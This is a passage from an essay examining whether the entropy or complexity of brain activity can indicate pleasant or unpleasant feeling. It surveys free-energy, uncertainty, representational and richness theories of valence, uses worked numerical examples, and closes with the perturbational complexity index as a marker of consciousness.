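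The best support for the theory is the range of cases it could explain. A plain blue sky has simple content, but seeing it can still be a highly differentiated state if the brain could have been in many other stable states. The theory could also explain why people enjoy songs about heartbreak. On Barrett's account, a good song makes the experience of heartbreak richer than usual, and the added richness feels good even though the subject is sad. Barrett also predicts that pleasant states should need a larger supply of energy, because keeping more states stable takes energy. Testing this would not be simple. According to a warning Barrett quotes, the brain's total energy use has no clear correlation with its level of consciousness. The way the brain organises its energy use may matter more than the total.

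Pain is the hardest case for the theory, and Barrett mostly discusses positive valence. He describes an intense sensory pleasure as strong but narrow, which seems equally true of a severe toothache. Both also make it difficult to read, so Barrett could not easily distinguish them by arguing that pain makes other states harder to reach. To do so, researchers would need a measure of differentiated-ness that did not rely on knowing how the person felt. Barrett calls the theory a speculative hypothesis, and wrote in 2022 that he knew of no attempt to measure a signature of valence in the brain's dynamics.

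### Are pleasant states rarer?

An argument from probability leads to nearly the opposite prediction. A random change to a working computer program usually breaks it, because far more programs fail than work. If pleasant brain states are similarly rare among possible brain states, random disturbances should usually make a pleasant state worse, and more random brain activity should tend to feel worse.

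The main evidence for this is that pain looks easy to cause, while pleasure seems to need many conditions to be met at once. The body has nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damage and fairly reliably cause pain, but it seems to have no matching receptors for pleasure. Sugar tastes good to a hungry person but can disgust someone who is full or nauseous, and enjoying a melody takes a lot of processing in the brain.

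Evolution could explain this difference even if pleasant states were common. Burns are always harmful, whereas sugar is only sometimes useful, so a sugar receptor that always caused pleasure would sometimes lead an animal to eat sugar it didn't need. Ignoring a predator is also usually more harmful than missing a meal. The lack of pleasure receptors is therefore weak evidence about how many pleasant states there are.

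It isn't clear how to count the states. Suppose, unrealistically, that a brain feels good whenever a certain group of neurons fires more than 50 times per second, and that the rate can be anywhere from 1 to 100. Pleasant states take up about half of the range on a linear scale, but the same states take up only 15% on a logarithmic scale, which is also commonly used for firing rates. Anyone who claims that pleasant states are rare therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale, and the most relevant scale would be the one that matches how often real disturbances produce each state.

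Even if pleasant states are rare on the right scale, a disturbance would not always make things worse. Suppose that 10% of states are pleasant, 30% neutral and 60% unpleasant, and a disturbance moves the brain to one of them at random. Someone in a pleasant state would then have a 90% chance of ending up somewhere worse, while someone in an unpleasant state would have a 40% chance of ending up neutral or better. Smaller disturbances probably leave the brain close to where it started, so their effect also depends on which states are nearby. If higher entropy means that the brain spends its time more evenly across all its states, average valence should move towards the average of those states, which would be worse for a happy person but could be better for someone in agony.

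### A middle amount is best

People often find very simple patterns dull and very complicated ones confusing. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that pleasantness rises and then falls as a stimulus becomes more novel or complex, forming an inverted U. He labeled the horizontal axis "arousal potential", meaning the power of a stimulus to arouse someone. This curve can result from combining two responses, a reward that begins at low arousal potential and an aversion that begins at higher levels and eventually outweighs the reward.

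In a mathematical version of this idea, Yanagisawa (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential*, treats arousal potential as the amount of information that a stimulus gives the brain to process. The brain starts with beliefs about the possible causes of what it senses, called the prior. After a sensation x, it updates them to new beliefs, called the posterior. The surprise of x is −log p(x), where p(x) is how probable x was under the brain's model. Yanagisawa calls this quantity free energy and splits it into two parts:

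free energy = −log p(x) = G + U

G is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from posterior to prior, which measures how much the beliefs changed. Yanagisawa interprets it as novelty. U is the average of −log p(x | cause) over the posterior. It is large when x is improbable even given its likely causes, and Yanagisawa interprets it as perceived complexity.

Suppose a viewer thinks an insect has a 3/4 chance of being a moth and a 1/4 chance of being a butterfly. The viewer then sees an outline that no moth has but half of all butterflies have. The probability of seeing it was 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so its surprise is 3 bits. The viewer's belief in "butterfly" rises from 1/4 to 1, so G is 2 bits. The outline had a probability of only 1/2 even for a butterfly, so U is 1 bit.

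Yanagisawa's calculation gives a formula for the horizontal axis of the inverted U, but Yanagisawa takes the curve's shape from Berlyne. To test the combination, Yanagisawa asked 20 university students to rate 48 butterfly outlines on nine-point scales for unfamiliarity, complexity and beauty. Yanagisawa averaged the ratings for each outline, then compared the sum of unfamiliarity and complexity with beauty. A straight line explained 0.4% of the variance in beauty, while a quadratic curve shaped like an inverted U explained 58%.

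The hump is fairly convincing for these outlines, but its position is less certain. The published quadratic equation peaks at about 3.7, while a second, bell-shaped curve peaks at around 5, according to the text. Averaging can also create a hump that no individual has. If half the students' beauty ratings rose up to the middle and then levelled off, and the other half's stayed level up to the middle and then fell, the average would peak in the middle, though no student's ratings both rose and fell. The students also rated the outlines, not their own feelings.

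The complexity in this experiment was that of the outlines, and Yanagisawa did not record brain activity. The complexity of a stimulus and that of the brain's response can differ a lot. Television static is almost perfectly random, but a person watching it may soon become bored and drowsy, which would lower the Lempel-Ziv complexity of their EEG. Someone looking at a blank wall may be planning a holiday in detail. An inverted U for the complexity of pictures therefore doesn't imply one for the complexity of brain activity.

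If brain activity followed such a curve, a simple correlation could miss it, as the straight line did with the butterflies. Two people could also have the same complexity score but be on opposite sides of their own peaks, so an increase would help one and harm the other. Researchers would need to measure each person at several levels of complexity to estimate where their peak was.

Morten Kringelbach, Gustavo Deco and colleagues apply the idea of an optimum to the brain itself. They connect wellbeing with metastability, in which the brain lingers in one pattern of activity after another without settling permanently. Researchers commonly measure metastability as the standard deviation, over time, of the synchrony between brain regions. Synchrony is 0 when the regions' rhythms have no fixed relation and 1 when they move together perfectly. A brain with a constant synchrony of 0.5 has a metastability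 score of 0, and a brain that spends equal time at 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.3. The score doesn't show how long the brain lingers in each pattern, because it is the same whether the brain switches ten times per second or once per minute.

This idea suits long-term wellbeing better than momentary feelings, because researchers can only compute the standard deviation of synchrony over a stretch of time. It also risks being circular. If "optimal" just means the level that happy people have, no result could contradict the theory. Researchers could avoid this by estimating the optimal level in one group and using it to predict wellbeing in another.

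### Falling free energy

A person can get used to a high level of uncertainty, or become upset when a low level starts to rise. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, therefore define valence by the change in free energy rather than by its level. They use the more general kind of free energy from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. The brain usually cannot compute the exact posterior, so it uses an approximate belief q about the causes of its sensations. Free energy is then

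F = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(x)

The first term is how far the approximate belief is from the exact posterior. It is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise of x. When the approximation is perfect, the first term is zero and F equals Yanagisawa's free energy. (The word "complexity" switches meaning between the two papers. Joffily and Coricelli use it for the divergence between belief and prior, which is Yanagisawa's "novelty".)

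The brain can reduce F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that its sensations match what it expects. Joffily and Coricelli define valence as minus the rate of change of free energy:

valence = −dF/dt

If one person's free energy, F, falls from 10 to 6 in one second while another's rises from 2 to 4, Joffily and Coricelli's theory gives them average valences of +4 and −2. The first person feels better, although their free energy is higher throughout. If F stays at 2 or at 10, valence is zero. If Joffily and Coricelli are right, a theory that used the level of F would give the wrong valence in all these cases.

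They also distinguish several emotions by the second derivative, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. The sequences in the table are invented to illustrate their definitions.

| Emotion | What free energy does | Example sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Falls faster and faster | 10, 9, 7 |
| Happiness | Falls more and more slowly | 10, 8, 7 |
| Fear | Rises faster and faster | 2, 3, 5 |
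| Unhappiness | Rises more and more slowly | 2, 4, 5 |
| Relief | Stops rising and starts to fall | 4, 6, 5 |
| Disappointment | Stops falling and starts to rise | 6, 4, 5 |

The definitions imply that a person must pass through relief to go from a negative emotion to a positive one, because F has to stop rising before it can fall.

Joffily and Coricelli support their theory with the everyday examples of magic tricks and jokes. Both begin with something that makes no sense, and they suggest that the greatest pleasure comes when the audience works it out. They also propose that valence helps an agent adjust how fast it learns. When F is rising, the world has probably changed, so the agent should trust its old beliefs less and learn faster. When F is falling, its beliefs are working and it can learn more slowly.

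Joffily and Coricelli tested this use of valence in simulations. An artificial agent tracked a probability that was fairly steady at first, then changed often, then was steady again. Without a valence signal, the agent grew increasingly certain that the probability was 0.5, roughly its average over the run, and missed the changes. With the signal, the agent became less certain after unexpected inputs and followed the changes much better. It performed similarly to a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable its environment was. In 100 further runs, the agent was also more uncertain after hope and fear than after happiness and unhappiness, which fits the usual view that people hope for and fear things they are unsure about. These results show that the signal is useful for learning, but they cannot show that people feel it as pleasantness, because the study used simulated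 agents and collected no ratings from people.

One problem is that surprises can be pleasant and expected events can be awful. Joffily and Coricelli reply that the brain's model has many levels, each with its own free energy and valence. If a friend who lives far away appears at the door, the visit violates expectations about where the friend is, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. If a pedestrian sees a bicycle about to hit them, the bicycle is moving as they expect objects to move, but the coming collision violates their expectation that they can walk down the street safely. Joffily and Coricelli suspect that felt valence mostly reflects the higher levels.

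This reply makes mixed feelings easy to explain, since one level can be positive while another is negative. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because after almost any result a researcher could find one level where expectations were fulfilled and another where they were violated. Joffily and Coricelli answer that people should test the theory together with a specific model of the brain's expectations. That works if researchers choose the levels and their weights before they see the ratings.

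Lasting feelings are a more serious problem. Adding up valence over time gives

total valence = F at the start − F at the end

If valence is minus the rate of change of total free energy (F), the total valence over a day depends only on F at the start and end. If F is 5 when someone wakes up and 5 when they go to bed, the pleasant and unpleasant parts of their day must balance exactly, even if they had a migraine from breakfast to dinner. Adding more levels doesn't change this if their weights stay the same, because the total still depends only on the values at the start and end. A defender could say that the weights change during the day, or that people feel increases in F more strongly than decreases, but then valence would no longer be simply minus the rate of change of F.

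Similar theories may explain long-lasting feelings better. *How mood tunes prediction* links mood to expectations about how free energy will change. Someone who says their day is going badly may expect things to keep getting worse, even if nothing is changing at that moment. Such a mood could last for weeks while free energy stays nearly constant.

The psychologist Sander Van de Cruys also connects valence with how fast people reduce their prediction errors, the differences between what they expect and what they sense. *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* traces this idea to older theories about goals. A thirsty person's goal is to drink, and they feel better as they get closer to it. Newer theories treat goals as one kind of expectation, so solving a puzzle could feel good for the same reason as reaching for a glass of water.

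Valence may also reflect people's confidence in their own model of the world. In the version Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed in 2021, it reflects confidence in one's model of how to act. When events suggest that a person's way of choosing actions is working, their confidence rises and they feel better. For example, a hiker who has been lost for an hour might remember a reliable way to find north. The forest looks the same and the hiker is no closer to getting out, but they now trust their plan. A theory that only counted errors in current sensations would predict no change in feeling, whereas one based on confidence in action would predict an improvement. This version doesn't easily explain why someone can be confident in their actions and still be in pain, such as a nurse who knows exactly how to treat their own burn.

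### Uncertain beliefs and irregular brain activity

*Working With the Predictable Life of Patients* says that people dislike both surprise and uncertainty, which is average surprise. Average surprise is Shannon entropy, so this suggests higher entropy should feel worse. In 2012, Jacob Hirsh, Raymond Mar and Jordan Peterson used the term "psychological entropy" for a person's uncertainty about how to interpret a situation and what to do about it, and linked it to anxiety. If a friend has not replied to a message and there are four equally likely explanations, the entropy is 2 bits. It drops to zero when the friend calls to say their phone was broken.

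The theory works well for anxiety but less well for unpleasantness in general. A patient with a 50% chance of having a serious illness has 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. If a test shows that they have it, that uncertainty drops to zero, but they probably feel worse. A supporter could point out that the result creates new uncertainty about treatment and survival. Grief for someone who has died is harder to explain this way, because the loss itself is certain. People also seek out uncertainty when they watch a close football match and avoid hearing the score beforehand.

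These theories are about the entropy of a person's beliefs, whereas the entropy that researchers compute from an EEG is that of voltages. The two are easy to confuse because they can share a formula. For example, if a belief about the temperature outside follows a Gaussian curve with standard deviation σ, its differential entropy has the same formula as that of a Gaussian brain signal. But σ measures the person's uncertainty in degrees for the belief and the size of the voltage swings in microvolts for the EEG, so someone can become less sure about the temperature without having larger brain waves.

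Either kind of entropy can be high while the other is low. Suppose a group of neurons represents the probability of rain by its firing rate, with 50 spikes per second standing for 50%. A person who has no idea whether it will rain has 1 bit of uncertainty, the most possible for a yes-or-no question, but these neurons fire at a perfectly steady 50 spikes per second. Someone watching a familiar action film knows what will happen next, but the fast cuts and explosions can cause very irregular activity in the visual parts of the brain.

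Uncertainty and neural variability would be more closely connected if the brain represented uncertainty by sampling, with its activity switching between possible answers in proportion to their probabilities. A person unsure about rain would then have neurons that switched between a "rain" pattern and a "no rain" pattern, and greater uncertainty would produce more varied activity. Even then, a scalp electrode would record the combined activity of these neurons and millions of others that represent different things or nothing uncertain. Researchers could not tell from a rise in EEG entropy which belief had become less certain, or whether the person cared about it.

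A correlation between EEG complexity and pleasantness would therefore neither confirm nor refute the theories about beliefs. EEG can still help to test them if researchers first work out what the person believes. Yanagisawa reports that, in an earlier study with two colleagues, the model's novelty term corresponded to both people's reports of surprise and the P300, a voltage change that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event. The P300 is a single response, so its size doesn't measure how varied the whole recording is.

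A test of the free-energy theories of valence could use a similar method. Participants would play a game with known probabilities and rate their feelings after each round. The researchers would estimate the participants' beliefs from their choices, then calculate free energy for each round. To separate the level of free energy from its change, some rounds would have high but falling free energy and others low but rising free energy, as in the example of 10 to 6 and 2 to 4. Average winnings would have to be equal in both kinds of round, since people also feel better when they win money. The same analysis could include Lempel-Ziv complexity from an EEG, to test whether it predicted the ratings better than the estimated beliefs did.

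## Why a measure of diversity does not by itself say pleasant or unpleasant

Entropy depends only on how often a brain is in each of its states, not on which states they are or how they feel. Two people could therefore, in principle, have the same entropy and opposite feelings. How serious a problem this is depends on whether diversity is supposed to be a marker of valence or what valence consists of.

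### Swapping pleasant and unpleasant states

Suppose a brain moves among four states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two common states are pleasant, with a valence of +1, and the two rare ones are unpleasant, with a valence of −1. Then

entropy = 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits

mean valence = 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.4

If the two common states are unpleasant and the two rare ones pleasant, the entropy is still 1.85 bits, but the mean valence is −0.4. Making other pairs of states pleasant gives means of +0.2, 0 and −0.2, with the same entropy.

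Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same limitation. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a string doesn't change the count, because the same stretches match before and after the swap. For example, 0001101001000101 becomes 1110010110111010, and both contain six patterns. Reversing the sign of every voltage in a recording causes this swap. It also leaves the variance, differential entropy, sample entropy and permutation entropy unchanged. If positive voltages at some electrode went with pleasant moments and negative ones with unpleasant moments, each of these measures would have the same value for a mostly pleasant recording and its mostly unpleasant sign-reversed copy.

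Someone who thinks valence consists in diversity can reject the example, because it assumes that each state has a valence of its own. Swapping the fast and slow molecules in a gas doesn't change its temperature, but this doesn't show that temperature is something other than molecular energy, because no single molecule has a temperature of its own. Similarly, Barrett thinks that how a blue sky feels depends on the other states the brain could have been in, so nobody could reverse the valence of that experience without changing something else.

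This reply is fair, but entropy over a longer period can be the same for two people who spent different amounts of time in pain. Suppose that in ten seconds one person has a cramp for four seconds and another has a cramp for six, and each is comfortable the rest of the time. Counting only these two states, the entropy over the ten seconds is 0.97 bits for both people. A defender of the identity claim has to say either that they felt equally good overall, which is hard to believe, or that brain activity is less diverse during the cramp itself. Researchers could test the second claim by recording several cramps and comparing equally short segments from cramp and comfort.

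The swapping argument also doesn't rule out entropy as a marker of mood. Suppose a brain spends equal time in four states during pleasant moods, but during unpleasant moods spends 85% of its time in one state and 5% in each of the others. Its entropy would be 2 bits in pleasant moods and about 0.85 bits in unpleasant ones, so entropy would be a good guide to mood in that brain. A doctor only needs to know how real patients' brains work, even if a brain with the opposite pattern is imaginable. Experiments would have to establish the link, since it doesn't follow from the definition of entropy.

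### Where neutral would be

Valence can be positive or negative, but most diversity measures, such as Shannon entropy, cannot be negative. Suppose more diversity feels better. If zero entropy were neutral, no experience could be unpleasant. If zero were the worst possible feeling, neutral would be somewhere above it, but the formula does not determine where. Differential entropy can be negative, but its zero cannot mark neutral either, because where it falls depends on the units of measurement.

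One solution is to compare each person's score with their own average. If someone's normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity is usually 0.40, a score of 0.44 would count as pleasant and 0.36 as unpleasant. This removes the effects of many differences between people, such as skull thickness, and it could work for someone whose average mood is neutral.

Treating a person's average complexity as neutral fails for someone who usually feels bad. If constant back pain keeps a woman's complexity at 0.36, that is also her average, so her pain counts as neutral. If a weak painkiller then raises her score to 0.38, her experience counts as pleasant although she is still in pain. The average also depends on which hours are included. Sixteen waking hours at 0.40 and eight sleeping hours at 0.25 average 0.35, so every waking hour would count as pleasant. Leaving out sleep is sensible because the person is often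 unconscious, but the complexity score alone doesn't establish that.

Researchers could instead measure the complexity score at moments that a person rates as neutral. This is a good way to calibrate a marker, but the neutral point then depends on the ratings. Newborns cannot give ratings, and using an adult's neutral score for them would be risky because newborn and adult EEGs look very different. Another option is to equate valence with how fast diversity is rising. This rate has a natural zero, but the approach has the same trouble with lasting feelings as Joffily and Coricelli's theory.

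The neutral point would be less of a problem if pleasantness and unpleasantness were separate quantities that each started at zero. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the brain represents them separately, though people can still weigh one against the other. He links positive valence mainly to the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, and negative valence to the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. If he is right, researchers could perhaps measure diversity in each network. But they would be using the choice of network to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings, and diversity would at most measure how strong the feeling was. The networks may also be hard to find, because the meta-analysis found no region whose activity consistently rose or fell with valence.

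If pleasure and displeasure are separate quantities, a lack of pleasure is also not the same as displeasure. Carruthers describes a depressed person who looks at a blue sky or a bank of azaleas and feels nothing good. He thinks the unpleasantness comes from a further reaction, in which the absence of the usual joy itself seems bad. A measure that fell whenever pleasure disappeared would not distinguish this person from someone calmly indifferent to flowers.

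### Matched experiences and dreamless sleep

Some experiences seem to have similar content but opposite valence. In one of Carruthers's examples, jumping out of an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper believes their parachute works. The view, the wind and the racing heart are much the same either way. He also notes that people who vomit after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. If the taste is roughly the same as before, its richness cannot explain why it has become unpleasant.

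Defenders of the identity claim can reply that similar content doesn't guarantee equally diverse brain activity. The terrified jumper may be able to think only about the ground, while the exhilarated one notices the clouds and looks forward to telling friends. This prediction is plausible but still needs evidence. If researchers matched a pleasant and an unpleasant experience for content and arousal and found equally diverse brain activity, defenders would have to give up that measure of diversity.

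The Lempel-Ziv complexity of brain activity is low during dreamless sleep, so a theory that equates low complexity with unpleasantness seems to imply that people suffer every night. A defender of the theory can reply that it applies only to conscious states, and that a dreamless sleeper feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

Falling asleep is hard to reconcile with the claim that lower neural complexity always feels worse. Suppose a contented person's complexity drops gradually from 0.40 to 0.25 as they fall asleep, and they lose consciousness at 0.28. The claim implies that they would feel worst just before losing consciousness, but most people find drifting off neutral or pleasant. A defender could reply that complexity stays high until consciousness disappears and then drops suddenly, which researchers could check with EEG. Otherwise, the defender would need to give up the claim or find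 a measure of diversity that doesn't fall with drowsiness.

To show that two things are separate, neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which each occurs without the other. Finding only one without the other is weaker evidence. For example, if some people feel pain that isn't unpleasant, unpleasantness might still be what happens when pain sensations become strong enough. Finding someone who has the unpleasantness without the sensation would rule that out.

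*More of me! Less of me!* (Barlassina and Hayward, 2019) argues that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness can occur separately. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, report feeling pain but don't find it unpleasant. The paper also cites a 57-year-old man whom Ploner and colleagues studied after a stroke damaged the areas that process bodily sensation. Laser pulses of 200 millijoules caused a pinprick-like pain in his right hand. In his left hand, he felt no pain sensation even at 600 millijoules, but from 350 millijoules upwards he had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. He rejected every description on a list that included "hot", "touch" and "slight pain".

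Barlassina and Hayward treat this case as unpleasantness with no sensory content. Carruthers points out that their quotation leaves out the part of the original report where the man located the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder". He therefore still had a rough sense of where in his body something bad was happening. Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, goes further and thinks pain cannot be unpleasant without some sensory component. The case is good evidence that an experience can be unpleasant with very little sensory detail, but weak evidence that it can be unpleasant with none, especially since it involves only one patient.

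A double dissociation between valence and brain diversity would need one condition that changed diversity but not valence, and another that changed valence but not diversity. Psychedelic drugs may help provide these conditions, because they raise diversity and can bring either bliss or panic. Failing to find a difference in diversity would not show that diversity stayed the same, because a small or noisy study could easily miss a difference.

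Even a convincing double dissociation would show only that neither valence nor diversity is necessary or sufficient for the other. The two could still be correlated in most situations, or one could influence the other. Height, for example, helps to predict weight even though some short people weigh more than some tall people. The dissociation would show that valence and diversity are not identical and that diversity cannot be a perfect marker of valence, but it could be an imperfect one.

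### What a feeling represents or commands

Several philosophers explain valence by what an experience represents or commands. Evaluativists think that a pleasant experience represents something as good and an unpleasant one represents something as bad. David Bain defends this view for pain, and Carruthers extends it to all feelings. Carruthers compares valence to a sense of number. People can see that one bowl holds more cherries than another without counting them, and an animal might likewise sense that something is bad without having a concept of badness. He thinks valence represents adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps or harms an animal's survival and reproduction.

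Imperativists think valence is a command. According to Barlassina and Hayward, a pleasant experience commands more of itself and an unpleasant one commands less. When someone's hand is under scalding water, part of their experience represents a burning disturbance in the hand, while another part commands less of the whole experience. This could explain why bad feelings motivate people without any further desire. Someone who sees an apple reaches for it only if they want one, but a person in misery needs no extra reason to want the misery to stop.

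Carruthers objects to the idea that an unpleasant experience commands less of itself. He argues that such a command should make people automatically look away from gruesome accidents, yet these attract their attention. He also thinks that a command should involve brain areas that plan actions, whereas valence signals are mostly elsewhere. The objection about attention doesn't seem decisive, because a command to look away could compete with curiosity.

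Imperativists also have objections. Carruthers describes one of their examples, in which a trainee doctor and an expert both see that an injury is bad, but only the trainee finds the sight unpleasant. He replies that the expert judges the injury to be bad without having the more basic, non-conceptual impression of badness. Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue in *The informational profile of valence* that pleasant and unpleasant states function in the mind more like commands than evaluations.

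If either theory is right, diversity is not what makes a feeling pleasant. Suppose a brain signal can represent only "good" or "bad". Its entropy is 0.47 bits whether it represents "good" 90% of the time or "bad" 90% of the time. Barlassina and Hayward distinguish what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant at all from what makes it one rather than the other. Diversity might help show whether there is a feeling, or how strong it is, without showing whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

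A supporter of the identity claim would reject both theories. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) contrasts his view with one in which valence is an intrinsic quality of experience, and a diversity theory would fit the second view better. He thinks the evidence favours a representational view, but imperativists and evaluativists still disagree about valence's most basic features, so neither theory is secure enough to refute the identity claim on its own. Both theories also allow diversity to be a marker of valence. A strong command to end an experience might narrow a person's attention and make their brain activity less varied.

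### Campero's thirteen indicators

*Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) collects 13 proposals about what a system must do to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. The proposals come from research on animals, medicine, philosophy and artificial intelligence, and none of them is a measure of diversity.

| Indicator | Main idea |
|---|---|
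| 1. Anticipatory behavioural autonomy | The system chooses actions by predicting how desirable future states will be |
| 2. Hedonic-cognitive interface | Pleasure and displeasure connect bodily needs to goal-directed choices |
| 3. Seymour's reinforcement learning model | Pain is an internal signal for learning |
| 4. Actor-critic | "Liking" evaluates outcomes and "wanting" guides action |
| 5. Hierarchical forward model | One model predicts sensory processing and another predicts the first model's errors |
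| 6. Conscious Turing Machine | An intense pain signal takes over short-term memory |
| 7. Cost of bidding | Competing plans pay a cost, felt as pain, to signal confidence |
| 8. Hierarchical theories of self | Emotions evaluate signals from the body as part of a model of the self |
| 9. Imperativism about pain | Signals carry more information about actions than about the world |
| 10. Threshold theory | Pain begins when damage signals become strong enough |
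| 11. Appraisal theories | Emotions evaluate how much events matter to the organism |
| 12. Predictive processing | Feelings depend on predictions about the body and their errors |
| 13. Animal assessment criteria | Pain requires damage detection, integration, trade-offs and learning |

The absence of diversity measures from Campero's list is only weak evidence against them. The list is not exhaustive, as Campero says, and Campero was looking for functions that a system performs. A statistic computed from brain signals would probably not qualify, even if it predicted valence well. The list does show that many researchers look for valence in how a system learns, chooses and evaluates, rather than in how varied its activity is.

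Imperativism about pain comes closest, because it uses mutual information, which is computed from entropies. Campero illustrates it with a game by Martínez and Klein in which a damage sensor in a fingernail sends one of four messages to the brain's motor cortex. The messages mean "protect the nail" with very high, high, low or no priority. In a healthy nail, severe pressure leads to "high", mild pressure to "low" and no pressure to "none". If the nail is inflamed, each message moves up one level.

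If all six combinations of pressure and inflammation are equally likely, the message carries 1.92 bits of information about the action, because the motor cortex always carries out the action the message specifies. The message carries only 0.92 bits about the pressure, since "high" could mean severe pressure on a healthy nail or mild pressure on an inflamed one. The difference is meant to show that the message is more like a command than a description. However, the message also carries 1.92 bits about pressure and inflammation together, so the result depends on leaving inflammation out of the description of the world. The mutual information would also be the same if the four messages were commands to seek contact instead of avoid it.

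Some predictive processing theories, such as Van de Cruys's, link valence to how fast prediction errors shrink. Errors that fall from 10 to 8 to 7 have the same variance and Shannon entropy as errors that rise from 7 to 8 to 10, so neither measure shows whether errors are shrinking or growing.

### Richness as a limit on valence

Richness might limit how good or bad an experience can be, even if it doesn't determine which. If so, simple experiences would always be close to neutral, while rich ones could be anywhere from wonderful to terrible.

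Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, distinguish two kinds of richness. Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives through a given sense. For vision, it includes how much the animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice and how well it can sort what it sees into categories. An elephant probably has richer experiences of smell than a human but poorer visual ones. Evaluative richness is how rich an animal's pleasant and unpleasant feelings are. It depends on how many things the animal can evaluate at once and how sensitive it is to small differences between them. One way to study it is through trade-offs, such as rats putting up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink.

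Birch and colleagues treat perceptual richness and evaluative richness as separate concepts that may turn out to be correlated. Perceptual richness alone doesn't seem to guarantee that an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Dung discusses David Chalmers's "Vulcans", imaginary beings who are conscious but have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. If such beings are possible, they could see a tree in full detail without enjoying the sight. But some feelings need perceptual detail. For example, a person who cannot tell two notes apart will miss much of the pleasure of a melody.

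It is easier to defend the claim that simple animals have a smaller variety of feelings than the claim that their feelings are less intense. Suppose a simple animal evaluates one thing at a time as −1, 0 or +1, while a more complex animal evaluates four things at once on the same scale. The simple animal has 3 possible evaluative states and the complex one has 81. Whether the complex animal can also feel better or worse depends on how its evaluations combine. If they add up, its total can range from −4 to +4. If they average out, the range is −1 to +1, the same as the simple animal's. A more sensitive animal that can also register −0.5 and +0.5 has more possible feelings, but its best and worst feelings are the same.

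Dung thinks that feeling more pleasant or unpleasant things at once probably allows more extreme wellbeing, which favours adding them up. But he also thinks that intensity varies partly independently of richness and matters more. A numbing sadness can be very bad without being complex, and a cluster headache is extremely painful whatever else the person is feeling. If these experiences are as simple as they seem, they refute the claim that richness strictly limits intensity. It could still be true that richer experiences can be more extreme on average.

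Researchers could test the looser version by measuring the spread of valence ratings. Suppose people's ratings on a nine-point scale range from 4 to 6 when diversity is low and from 1 to 9 when it is high, and average 5 in both cases. Diversity would then predict how far a rating was from neutral, but not whether the person felt good or bad. Arousal is often related to valence in the same way, so researchers would need to check whether diversity still predicted the spread among people with similar arousal.

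Researchers would also learn more from a limit about what an animal can feel than about what it is feeling. Dung defines an animal's capacity for wellbeing as the range between its best and worst possible levels, and a chicken with a wide range could be anywhere within it. Researchers are still far from being able to estimate even that range from brain activity. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* notes that people who lose their sight through damage to the retina or visual cortex can still feel pleasure and pain, so a large loss of perceptual richness need not remove valence. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, which applies the framework to crows and their relatives, says it is still difficult to give the dimensions precise values. It would also be hard to separate the two kinds of richness in a scalp recording, because a crowded street could cause varied activity in the visual areas of someone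 who felt nothing about it.

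## What brain entropy does track: wakefulness, richness and a conflict over contentless states

Diversity measures have their best record in detecting whether someone is conscious at all, a question that comes before valence. The clearest figures come from the perturbational complexity index, which distinguishes ordinary wakefulness from anaesthesia, coma and deep sleep, and separates groups of brain-injured patients. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* gives 0.31 as the cutoff below which researchers generally consider a person unconscious. Patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, scored 0.19 to 0.31. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness, scored 0.32 to 0.49. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* credits these ranges to Casali and colleagues,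 who developed the index.

### Whether an unresponsive patient is suffering

Suppose two minimally conscious patients both score 0.40. One has an infected pressure sore and the other is comfortable. The score suggests that both are conscious and so could suffer, but a doctor cannot use it to tell which one is in pain.

A low score is more informative in principle, because an unconscious patient doesn't suffer, but withholding painkillers because of it would be risky. The ranges for the two groups of patients almost touch, and a weak or badly placed pulse can also lower the score. Leaving a conscious patient in pain usually does more harm than giving an unconscious one a painkiller they don't need, so a high score is a good reason to treat possible pain.

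The index also changes little between very different waking experiences. Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, found that psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms, made spontaneous EEG more diverse but left the complexity of the response to a magnetic pulse unchanged. Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, found the same with ketamine, an anaesthetic that has psychedelic effects at low doses. Ort and colleagues suggest that brain regions become more independent under psilocybin, which makes spontaneous activity more varied. The response to a pulse also depends on how the regions affect each other. Neither result is a direct test of valence, but an index that doesn't change during a psychedelic experience seems unlikely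 to detect a bad mood.

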